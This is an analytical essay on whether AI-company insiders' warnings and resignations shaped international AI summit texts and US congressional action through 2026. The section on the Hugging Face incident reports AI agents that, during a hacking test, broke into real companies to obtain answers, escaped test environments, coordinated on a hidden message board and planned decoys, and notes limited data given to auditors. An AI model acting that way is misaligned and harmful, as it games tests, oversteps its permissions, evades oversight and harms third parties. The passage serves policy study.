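Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google at the start of May 2023, aged 75. He denied that he had left to attack the company. According to DW, he wrote on Twitter that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which had "acted very responsibly". He warned about the technology but did not accuse Google of anything. He cannot have timed the warning to a summit, because the British government did not announce one until five weeks later.

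On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

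The organisers first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and it then spread to the laboratories, where employees added their names. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that it was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private. The leaders' signatures were the new information. An open letter in March had asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but few of its more than 1,000 signatories came from the leading laboratories.

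The statement proposed no policy. Hendrycks said he had wanted to avoid diluting the message with a long list of remedies. Omitting policy proposals helped him collect signatures from people who disagreed about what to do. It also left the choice of remedy to whichever politician took up the warning.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter the same day and told broadcasters that his government was looking at the risk "very carefully", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. Eight days later he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. The UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, mentions the experts' warning of the previous week near the top, before it mentions the G7 talks in Japan and Sunak's meeting with the heads of the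 laboratories.

Eight days is little time to conceive a summit, and there is good evidence that the idea was older. On May 24, six days before the statement appeared, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. By then, Sunak had raised AI at the G7, and his government had set up a £100 million task force on AI models. ChatGPT was six months old, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had just asked the US Senate for regulation.

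According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), two people with knowledge of that meeting recalled Sunak asking the three executives why they had signed a statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He then invited them to the summit planned for November. This account fits the dates only if Sunak had heard about the signatures before the public did. He may have, since the statement had been circulating in the laboratories, but the sources may also have confused two conversations. If Sunak did know early, the statement influenced him as a private message from company heads and would fail Birkland's simultaneity condition.

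The statement probably did not cause the summit, but it gave Sunak his public reason for holding one and strengthened the case for focusing it on safety. Hinton's departure contributed indirectly, through the statement. Sunak kept citing the warning for months. In June he told a technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI" were sounding the alarm. A week before the summit, he quoted the statement in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) and said that when so many developers warn of such risks, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act".

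In the same speech he ruled out a rush to regulate, arguing that nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet understand. He also announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test new models.

### What the signatories agreed at Bletchley

The British government published the summit's five objectives on September 4, two months ahead. They included a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), a process for working together, and measures that companies should take. A draft communiqué existed by October 16. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of catastrophic harm* that officials hoped to settle the wording by October 25.

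On October 24, Hinton, fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and other academics published an open letter warning that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI. The Next Web's *'We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,' warn top academics* (2023) noted that the summit was a week away and suggested that the timing was deliberate. By then the negotiators had one day left on their own timetable.

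A late letter could add little because the draft already referred to "catastrophic" harm and was stronger on loss of control than the version that countries signed.

| Subject | Draft of October 16 | Declaration of November 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
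| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
| Source of the harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |

During negotiations over the Bletchley Declaration, someone removed the idea of an AI system that seeks power, in the same fortnight that Hinton and Bengio were publicly warning about it. The final text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), kept the word "catastrophic". The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed it, agreeing that developers of unusually powerful AI systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing.

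The most substantial output was the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak had announced before the delegates arrived. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch, and had about ten times the budget of its American counterpart, according to TIME. It often kept its results private, so outsiders could not tell whether its tests had made any model safer. Still, it was a working public body more than a year after the summit, and most of the insiders' later warnings produced less. Britain had also proposed a yearly expert report on the science of AI safety before the summit, in a document that accompanied the October draft.

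### Seoul and Paris

The Seoul summit took place six months later, on May 21 and 22, 2024. Jan Leike had explained his departure from OpenAI on May 17, but the timing looks coincidental because he wrote within days of leaving and about OpenAI's priorities. The deliberate intervention was again academic, a paper in *Science* in which twenty-five leading AI scientists told governments that they had done too little since Bletchley. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* explicitly presented the paper as a message to the coming summit.

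South Korea had widened the summit's subject to safety, innovation and inclusivity, and leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted a declaration on all three. A day later, ministers from a larger group agreed a statement that listed an AI system's ability to evade human oversight among the severe risks, which was closer to the scientists' worries than Bletchley's language had been. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would treat as intolerable. The companies are very unlikely to have agreed on these commitments in the four days after Leike's posts, and the commitments did not address his complaint about computing power for safety research.

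France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to jobs, investment, energy and AI for the public interest. Two weeks before it opened in February 2025, Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI the previous November, wrote on X that the pace of AI development terrified him. He was writing about the race between laboratories, and he posted the week a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek sent American technology shares down. That news is more likely than the summit to have prompted his post.

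The Paris signatories listed safety alongside openness, ethics and inclusion. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counts 61 signatories, including China, India and the African Union. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain wanted more on national security, while the American vice president, JD Vance, said in his speech that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Insider criticism could have done little about this kind of disagreement between governments.

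### Two resignations before New Delhi

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI on February 9, 2026, ten days before India's AI Impact Summit was due to adopt its declaration. At first glance, the timing looks coordinated.

Sharma had led Anthropic's research on safeguards, the protections against misuse of its models. In a letter to colleagues that he posted, he wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises" and not only from AI or bioweapons, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. He wanted work that better fitted his values. Business Today (2026) quoted a passage about an approaching "threshold" at which human wisdom would have to grow, and noted his references to the poets Rainer Maria Rilke and William Stafford. According to NE Herald's *'World in peril'*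 (2026), AI researchers and commentators read the letter as a protest about compromises on safety. His reported reasons concerned his own values and the state of the world, and included no demand of governments.

Hitzig's reasons were much more concrete. She had spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models, and she resigned because it had begun to show advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained her decision in a *New York Times* essay whose headline compared OpenAI with Facebook. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she accepted that models are expensive to run and that advertising brings in money, but she doubted that OpenAI still wanted to deal with the larger problems AI poses for society.

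Judging by both people's own accounts, their resignations fell near the summit by coincidence. They also came too late to affect the summit's declaration. On February 10, a day after both departures and a day before reports of Hitzig's essay, officials in Brussels sent national delegations a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The final version, in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), makes only small corrections to spelling and grammar and leaves the passage on security unchanged.

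According to The Week, India shifted the summit's focus from frontier risks to development and practical uses, under the slogan "People, Planet and Progress". One of the declaration's seven themes, which the organisers called chakras, is "Secure and Trusted AI". Under this theme, the signatories agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", recognised the importance of industry-led voluntary measures, and welcomed a shared collection of technical tools and benchmarks. The words "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration, and "voluntary" appears ten times.

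Attention to the resignations was modest. Sharma's post drew roughly 1 million views, against 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024, according to Fortune (2026), which attributes part of the difference to a changed political climate. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon in September 2026 passed 100 million views within days, when no summit was near. Views on X are a poor measure of the policy agenda, but Sharma's figure is lower than one would expect if a coming summit multiplied the audience for insiders.

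### The UN Dialogue

The United Nations meeting was foreseeable much further in advance than the summits were. Governments had promised it in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, and the General Assembly then established it by resolution (United Nations, 2026). Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported that the organisers had fixed four themes before they invited countries to help lead the discussions. Two of the themes were the social and economic effects of AI and the gap between countries that have the technology and those that do not.

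The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, with more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, issued a summary instead of a declaration for countries to sign. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) lists the recurring themes as global divides, capacity, human rights, the protection of children and cooperation. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the first point of convergence as broad agreement that AI holds promise if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks. Neither the themes nor this agreement shows any influence from warnings by company staff.

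Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, saw the meeting as a rare opportunity at a time when other routes to international cooperation were closing. That is a fair defence of it as a place to talk, but it held no vote, had no text to amend and put no company under scrutiny, which limited its use to an insider with a particular danger to report.

### How the safety language thinned

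| Meeting | Who agreed | Severe risks in the text | Follow-up on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Possible catastrophic harm, misuse, issues of control | Cooperation on safety research and more summits |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, then a larger group of ministers | Severe risks, including evasion of human oversight | Published safety frameworks from sixteen companies |
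| Paris, February 2025 | 61 signatories, without the US or UK | Safety as one aim among several | Little that was new |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | None named | Voluntary tools and benchmarks |
| Geneva, July 2026 | No signatories | Risks to weigh against opportunities, in the co-chairs' summary | Further dialogue |

The number of signatories tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the text on severe risks shrank to nothing. The two trends are probably connected, because 87 governments can more easily accept a text that commits them to nothing. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi one.

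The safety content of the summit texts mostly declined, even though staff at AI companies warned more often and more openly in 2024, 2025 and 2026 than in early 2023. If insider criticism had shaped the texts, that content should have grown as the criticism accumulated. The comparison is not a clean test, because the hosts and the American government also changed, but it suggests that the choice of host mattered far more than anything employees said in the weeks before a summit.

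### Why a summit is a hard target, and why insiders might still aim at one

An insider who speaks out in the final week before an AI summit is addressing governments whose officials have already agreed on the text. Bletchley's theme was public five months ahead and its objectives two months ahead, and New Delhi's text was nearly finished nine days before its adoption. Consensus makes late changes harder still. A bill can pass a legislature with nearly half the members opposed, but any addition to a summit text needs the consent of governments that may dislike it, and opponents can get a phrase softened simply by objecting.

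Even complete success at a summit would have produced only a sentence in a non-binding document, because ministers cannot legislate there. Of the two windows Signé describes, a summit can open the agenda window but not the decision window, so the insider's cause must still hold attention when ministers return to their parliaments.

Summit hosts also need the cooperation of the companies that insiders are criticising. In 2023 the British government asked the laboratories for their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system and the laboratories' most valuable property. It dropped the request when they refused. TIME reports that officials came to prioritise keeping the laboratories cooperative, since the government's testing depended on their consent. A minister in that position has reason to welcome warnings about AI in general but to be wary of warnings about a particular company.

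A summit can also be useful, because it brings together ministers, company heads and reporters who would not otherwise spend two days on the subject. GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* describes researchers who had spent their careers in laboratories and were slightly starstruck to share a podium with government leaders. The host also wants something to show for the occasion. The Institute for Government observed that concrete announcements were not guaranteed before Bletchley, yet Sunak had some by the end. People with a ready proposal can benefit from this, and the best example is the institute for testing models.

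However, the benefit went mostly to eminent scientists and company heads, who attended as guests. The summit did not obviously help employees who had resigned. Insiders most clearly influenced the summit series in May 2023, before it had a public agenda, when Sunak was still looking for a reason to take the lead on AI. A resignation in the week a summit opens may reach more reporters, but by then the host has already set the agenda.

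## Jacob Coxon's resignation and Congress in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X late on September 8, 2026, warning that AI could soon become too powerful to control. Unlike the scientists who spoke out before the summits, he had no meeting to influence. Congress was away and no committee was preparing a hearing, but dozens of members called for action within three days. By September 29, the main negotiations in the Senate had stopped without producing a bill.

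Seven weeks before Coxon's posts, OpenAI had admitted that its AI agents had hacked another company. More members of Congress reacted to Coxon's warning about a future disaster than to this accident, though both came in the same summer.

### The hack of Hugging Face

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. The press had already reported the break-in, but not who was behind it. According to Semafor, the agents were taking a test of their hacking ability and attacked the company to get the answers. About a week later Anthropic announced that its models had also escaped from test environments and entered real systems (Huamani, 2026, *Gambling with our lives*), reportedly at three companies.

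More details emerged over the next six weeks. Senator Richard Blumenthal collected many of them in a letter to Sam Altman, published on September 9 (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). The agents had built a message board to coordinate, and they planned for some to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys. Researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Blumenthal also cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had given its outside auditors, METR and Redwood, data on only one week of the operation. On September 3 the company released GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model that it acknowledged was harder to monitor.

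Congress did respond to the hack. Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu's office said OpenAI's admission prompted the bill (*Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). The 2024 staff warnings at OpenAI had taken a year to produce a bipartisan bill. On August 10, House Democrats sent letters to OpenAI, with 29 signatures, and Anthropic, with 22, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. Twenty representatives also asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human.

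By September 4 this activity had produced no results. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, found no committee preparing a hearing, and a congressional aide told her that the requests had disappeared "into the August recess void". The Senate was away until September 14. The House had come back briefly to pass a funding bill, and its Republican leaders had then cancelled two of the weeks remaining before the November 3 election. Members were also dealing with a war with Iran, a large budget bill, ethics scandals and their own campaigns.

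### Coxon's posts and his colleagues' replies

Coxon, aged 27, worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they kept going because they believed no competitor would act as responsibly. He wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...".

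Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also objected to private companies taking such a decision alone. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he was concerned about what a race would lead it to do later. His posts contained a judgement and a forecast, with no document and no incident that outsiders did not already know about, so they added little by Birkland's test of novelty.

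Press accounts differ on how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. Fortune ran the Associated Press story under a headline that put it at three years, but Coxon told Axios it was four months, in an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). The three years cover his work at both OpenAI and Anthropic, most of it at OpenAI.

Coxon had only four months to learn how Anthropic handles safety, though his criticism of OpenAI rested on longer experience. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any of their shares vest, so he left with none and had nothing to gain from the company's share price. He still held equity in OpenAI. His sacrifice was real but probably smaller than Daniel Kokotajlo's in 2024.

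Resignations accompanied by warnings were no longer unusual in the industry, but the replies to this one were. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" and cited the summer's hacks as evidence.

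All the serving OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 open letter did so anonymously. Hubinger and Marks used their own names while Anthropic was preparing to go public, reportedly as early as October and at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. A company can describe a departed researcher as unhappy or badly informed, but it would struggle to say the same of the person who runs its alignment research.

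The replies do not make the 10 percent figure reliable, because it is one expert's estimate and he gave no calculation with it. The level of concern was not new either. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put a 5 percent chance on extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The replies did establish that people in charge of safety at a leading company believed the danger was large and said so in public.

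### From September 9 to September 29

The first reactions came on Wednesday, September 9. Sanders said that the people building the technology admitted it could threaten humanity's future. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative from Florida, called for a special session of Congress on AI. Blumenthal sent his letter to Altman the same day, but it was about the rogue agents and did not mention Coxon.

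By Friday dozens of members had called for urgent action, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Solender described Congress as still having only "concepts of a plan". The Senate looked closer to acting. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) had reported on Thursday that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week.

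On Saturday Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the industry must slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Elon Musk added his support over the weekend. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, said Amodei's call had convinced him that development must slow so that government could catch up.

On Monday, September 14, the day the Senate returned, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On Tuesday, House Democrats met in private to discuss what to do. That day, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on the bill they had introduced together.

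On Wednesday, September 16, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the window for action before the election was "essentially shut". That evening John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. The next day 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the coming six-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards, as Stan (2026) reported in *Action, not vacation*.

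On September 29 the Senate talks reached what participants called a standstill. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat he was working with, told Everett and Gold that there would be no committee action before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated. The same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass his own AI safety bill, and Cruz objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Warner expected Congress to stay away until after the election. Also on September 29, Trump and the heads of AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

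The Senate bill was reportedly gaining momentum on September 10 and in serious doubt by September 15. Five days is short even for a surge of attention, and the calendar only partly explains the reversal.

### Which Senate bill existed

Accounts differ on what the Senate was considering in September. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with bringing Cruz, Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, together as sponsors of a new bill that would let regulators stop the release of dangerous models.

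No such bill had been introduced. On September 15, three days after that article, the text and details of the Thune-Klobuchar proposal were still unpublished, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Two weeks later, Cruz said the negotiators did not yet have bipartisan agreement on it. Work on the proposal also began before Coxon posted on September 8. Thune and Klobuchar had moved similar legislation through committee in the previous Congress, and a bill that might appear within a week of September 10 must already have been in preparation.

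Hawley and Blumenthal's bipartisan Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), would have the Energy Department run a programme to test advanced AI and assess the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. It was one of several proposals in circulation.

| Proposal | Main backers | What it would do | Position in mid-September |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Developers build in a shutdown that a human can operate; Homeland Security can order its use | Introduced on July 23 |
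| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | A kill switch under the companies' control | Paul objected on September 16 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | A federal testing programme in the Energy Department | Introduced; sponsors seeking a vote |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Large developers publish safety frameworks; federal law overrides state laws on AI development for three years | Introduced |
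| Thune-Klobuchar proposal | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R) | Companies test for catastrophic risks and report them | No published text |
| Pause and ban | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | A pause on advanced AI, a ban on superintelligence and up to 20 years in prison for violators | Announced in early September |
| Select committee | Ruben Gallego (D) in the Senate, Lieu in the House | A bipartisan AI committee, with subpoena power in Gallego's version | Leaders undecided |

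Five of the seven were public or under negotiation before Coxon resigned. As Kingdon would predict, members turned to proposals they already had. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that the doomsday warnings had "breathed new life" into existing proposals and that Lieu was promoting his July bill again. It also reported a new caucus on AI small businesses, whose listed aims included work on a federal framework.

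The proposals also had little to do with one another or with what Coxon had described. He had complained that competition was pushing companies to build superintelligence before anyone could control it. Only Sanders and Casar's proposed pause addressed that competition. A kill switch is meant for an agent that has already gone wrong, which was the problem in the Hugging Face incident.

### What the leaders of both chambers did

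Johnson had more power over the timetable than anyone else in the House, but he did not change it. The House had four days of business left before the election, and he gave some of that time to a bill on data centres. In television interviews on September 13, he said he would recall members if "we had the solution", but that Congress shouldn't rush into rules it did not understand. Two days later he told reporters that the warnings were overstated and that companies could police themselves. He preferred a meeting between Trump, congressional leaders and the companies. When that meeting took place on September 29, he promised "steady hands" and no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

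House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said on the 13th that lawmakers needed to "act urgently", ABC News reported in *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). He called the private caucus meeting and pointed to Trahan's bill as evidence of his party's work. He had not decided whether to create a select committee if his party won the House. Some Democrats disliked the idea because it would overlap with the jurisdictions of existing committees.

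In the Senate, Thune was both the majority leader and an author of the proposal under negotiation. He called it the right approach but would say only that "we'll see" whether it gained any traction. John Barrasso, his deputy, did not expect any solution to reach a vote. Several Republican senators said AI did not come up in any depth at their weekly policy lunch on September 15.

The Democrats were not united behind the proposal either. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was outside the talks and opposed any weak federal standard that overrode state laws. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive company, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups thought the negotiations risked letting the industry police itself. Anthropic, whose employees had raised the alarm, was therefore sceptical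 of the bill most likely to follow from it.

### Members who were not persuaded

The most senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. This is a reasonable way for legislators to filter claims, because they hear predictions of disaster about many subjects and cannot check most of them. The lawmaker still supported a select committee, arguing that it would save other committees from having to learn about AI in detail.

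In public, doubt about the remedy was more common than outright disbelief. Moran, a sponsor of the kill switch bill, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but wanted rules to start with the industry. Paul objected to Kennedy's bill on procedural grounds, calling it "crazy to get on the floor one day and regulate an entire industry" (Fox News, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). He wanted to hear from people in the industry and debate the structure first.

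Paul had a point about unanimous consent, which skips hearings and amendments. But Congress had had several years to hold that debate. According to Fox News, Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, had brought lawmakers and technology executives together three years earlier to sketch a plan, and no legislation on AI development had followed.

Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, doubted that Congress could act. He listed its unfinished work, including a budget and election security, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

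### The hack and the warning against one definition

Birkland's five attributes of a focusing event favour the hack.

| Attribute | Hack of Hugging Face | Coxon's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | The disclosure of July 21 was, but important details took six more weeks to emerge | Yes |
| Rare | OpenAI called it unprecedented, but similar cases followed within weeks | Warnings on resignation were common; named confirmation by serving team leaders was not |
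| Does harm or reveals possible harm | Both | Possible harm only, on insiders' word |
| Harm falls on a definable place or group | Yes, a few technology companies | No, because the claim covered everybody |
| Officials and public learn together | Yes, for OpenAI's role | Yes |

The hack had identifiable victims, and Blumenthal noted that breaking into the companies could be a federal crime.

However, the warning fits better with Birkland's condition that major actors should not control the event. OpenAI had some control over how the hack became public. It announced its agents' role, limited what the auditors could see, and had known about the German website for weeks before Reuters reported it on September 4. A researcher four months into his job was not a major actor, and nobody in Congress or at Anthropic seems to have expected what he wrote.

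Both events count as potential focusing events, so they have to be distinguished by their effects. The closest thing to a common measure is the number of signatures on letters from House Democrats. The larger of the two August letters had 29, and the September 17 letter had 107. The comparison is rough, because the letters asked for different things and the September one also served to embarrass a Republican Speaker seven weeks before an election. But other evidence also suggests that Coxon's posts had the larger effect. After the hack, the calls for hearings faded within a month. After Coxon's posts, the Democratic caucus held a meeting on AI, two senators tried to force bills through on the floor, and more Republicans joined in.

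In Kingdon's terms, AI safety rose on the governmental agenda but barely reached the decision agenda. A single objection blocked each of the two floor attempts, and party leaders scheduled no vote on a safety bill.

Coxon's warning influenced more members of Congress, but the hack had more influence on the content of policy. Lieu and Moran wrote their bill because of the hack. Hawley and Blumenthal based the argument in their September 15 letter on swarms of rogue agents that had hacked public websites, and the passages Axios published from the letter do not mention the resignation.

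### Why the warning reached more members

The best single explanation for why Coxon's warning made a difference is that his colleagues confirmed it. A member of Congress who repeated his claim on September 9 could cite the head of alignment science at the same company, which made the claim hard to dismiss as one man's fear. The News International gave the same reason for why his warning made a difference when Hinton's and Leike's had not. It overstated the contrast, since senators had written to OpenAI and heard from insiders in 2024, but no earlier resignation had drawn such open agreement from staff who stayed.

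The claim was also easy to repeat, because understanding "The people who build this think it may kill us" takes no technical knowledge. To explain the hack, a legislator had to describe a test environment, agents looking for the answers to their own exam, and a message board on a disused German site. Blumenthal even asked Altman about "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", features of Astra's design that might make its reasoning harder to inspect. The hack also appeared to have caused no physical injuries. Like the accident at Three Mile Island, it was important because of what it implied about future incidents.

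Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million views overnight and, according to Axios, 115 million by Wednesday, many times the audience for Leike's or Sharma's. Politicians care about numbers this large because they can use them to guess what voters will ask about. But the views were partly a result of the other causes, since many people presumably shared the posts because Hubinger had confirmed them or because the summer's news had made them believable.

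That news may have mattered as much as the confirmation. Coxon told Axios that the recent cyber incidents had made the danger evident, and Marks used them in his reply. Warner said of Congress, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment", and by September it had been through several small ones. This fits the suggestion by DeLeo and colleagues that accumulated experience opens windows more often than single events do. The two events were also not separate tests, because without the hacks Coxon might have posted something milder, or fewer people might have believed him.

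Congress was quiet about the hack on September 4 partly because its members were away, but their return from recess does not explain the first responses to Coxon's posts. The Senate did not return until September 14, and the House was also out during the week of the posts, so Luna, Sanders and the dozens of others whom Solender counted by the 11th were responding from outside the session. The return did make possible a second round of responses, which included the caucus meeting, the floor attempts and the letter about the recess.

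### What else was pushing Congress

Several parts of the response had begun before September 8. Sanders and Casar had already announced their ban, and members of Congress had been asking for hearings for weeks. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Nolan put the number of signers at more than 1,300. Amodei had also been calling for the government to require vetting of the most advanced models. Coxon therefore did not introduce AI safety to Congress, but these earlier events do not explain the jump in interest between September 4, when it had fizzled, and September 11.

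OpenAI's conduct is a better rival explanation for that week's events. The company released Astra on September 3, and the German website became public on September 4. A day or two before Coxon posted, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that racing towards AI that builds its own successors was risky, and favoured binding rules that might slow every company down. Blumenthal's letter shows that at least one senator would have pressed OpenAI on September 9 even without the resignation. However, most of the members Solender described were responding to the warnings from Anthropic.

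From September 12 onwards, the company heads' calls for regulation make Coxon's influence harder to isolate. By September 15, reporters were describing a Congress that could not act even though the industry itself had asked it to, which was the theme of the Associated Press's survey of lawmakers, Sloan and Jalonick's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). A chief executive who asks for limits on his own company is more surprising than a researcher who does, and Rogers named Amodei as the person who changed his mind. Amodei may have spoken partly because of Coxon, but there is no direct evidence of this. Coxon and his colleagues can fairly be credited with the rise between September 9 and 11, but they share the credit for the following week with the company heads.

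The companies' support also gave opponents an argument. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, replied that companies worried about the pace could slow themselves down without using Washington to restrain their competitors. Trump's allies in venture capital saw the alarm as a way for the largest companies to secure rules that suited them. This objection is weaker against Coxon, who had left the industry and held no Anthropic shares, than against Altman and Amodei, but Johnson adopted it anyway. Coxon had begun the week's debate, but he had little part in it once it turned to what the companies wanted.

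AI had become a central issue in the election campaign before Coxon resigned. Voters were already angry about data centres, electricity bills and the threat to jobs, and Barack Obama was urging Democrats who hoped to run for president to prepare a clear plan on AI. Candidates therefore had reasons to speak about AI regardless of what Coxon wrote, and some of the September activity was ordinary campaigning on a new subject.

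The election also gave both parties a reason to wait. Republican leaders wanted their members at home and had a president who opposed regulation. Democrats could blame Republicans for doing nothing and promise to act if they won. Representative Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, told Solender that AI should be a top priority in the next Congress, which would not meet until January 2027. Kennedy thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the election and unlikely in the weeks between the vote and the new Congress.

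## Three months after Coxon's warning

On September 29, 2026, the day the Senate's talks on an AI safety bill stalled, President Trump signed a voluntary agreement with six AI companies at the White House. Over the next ten weeks, Jacob Coxon testified in New York, Democrats won control of Congress, and members drafted three bills that would let the government block a dangerous AI model. Congress had passed none of them by the first week of December. However, a White House task force had agreed on the first deadlines with the companies.

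### The White House accord

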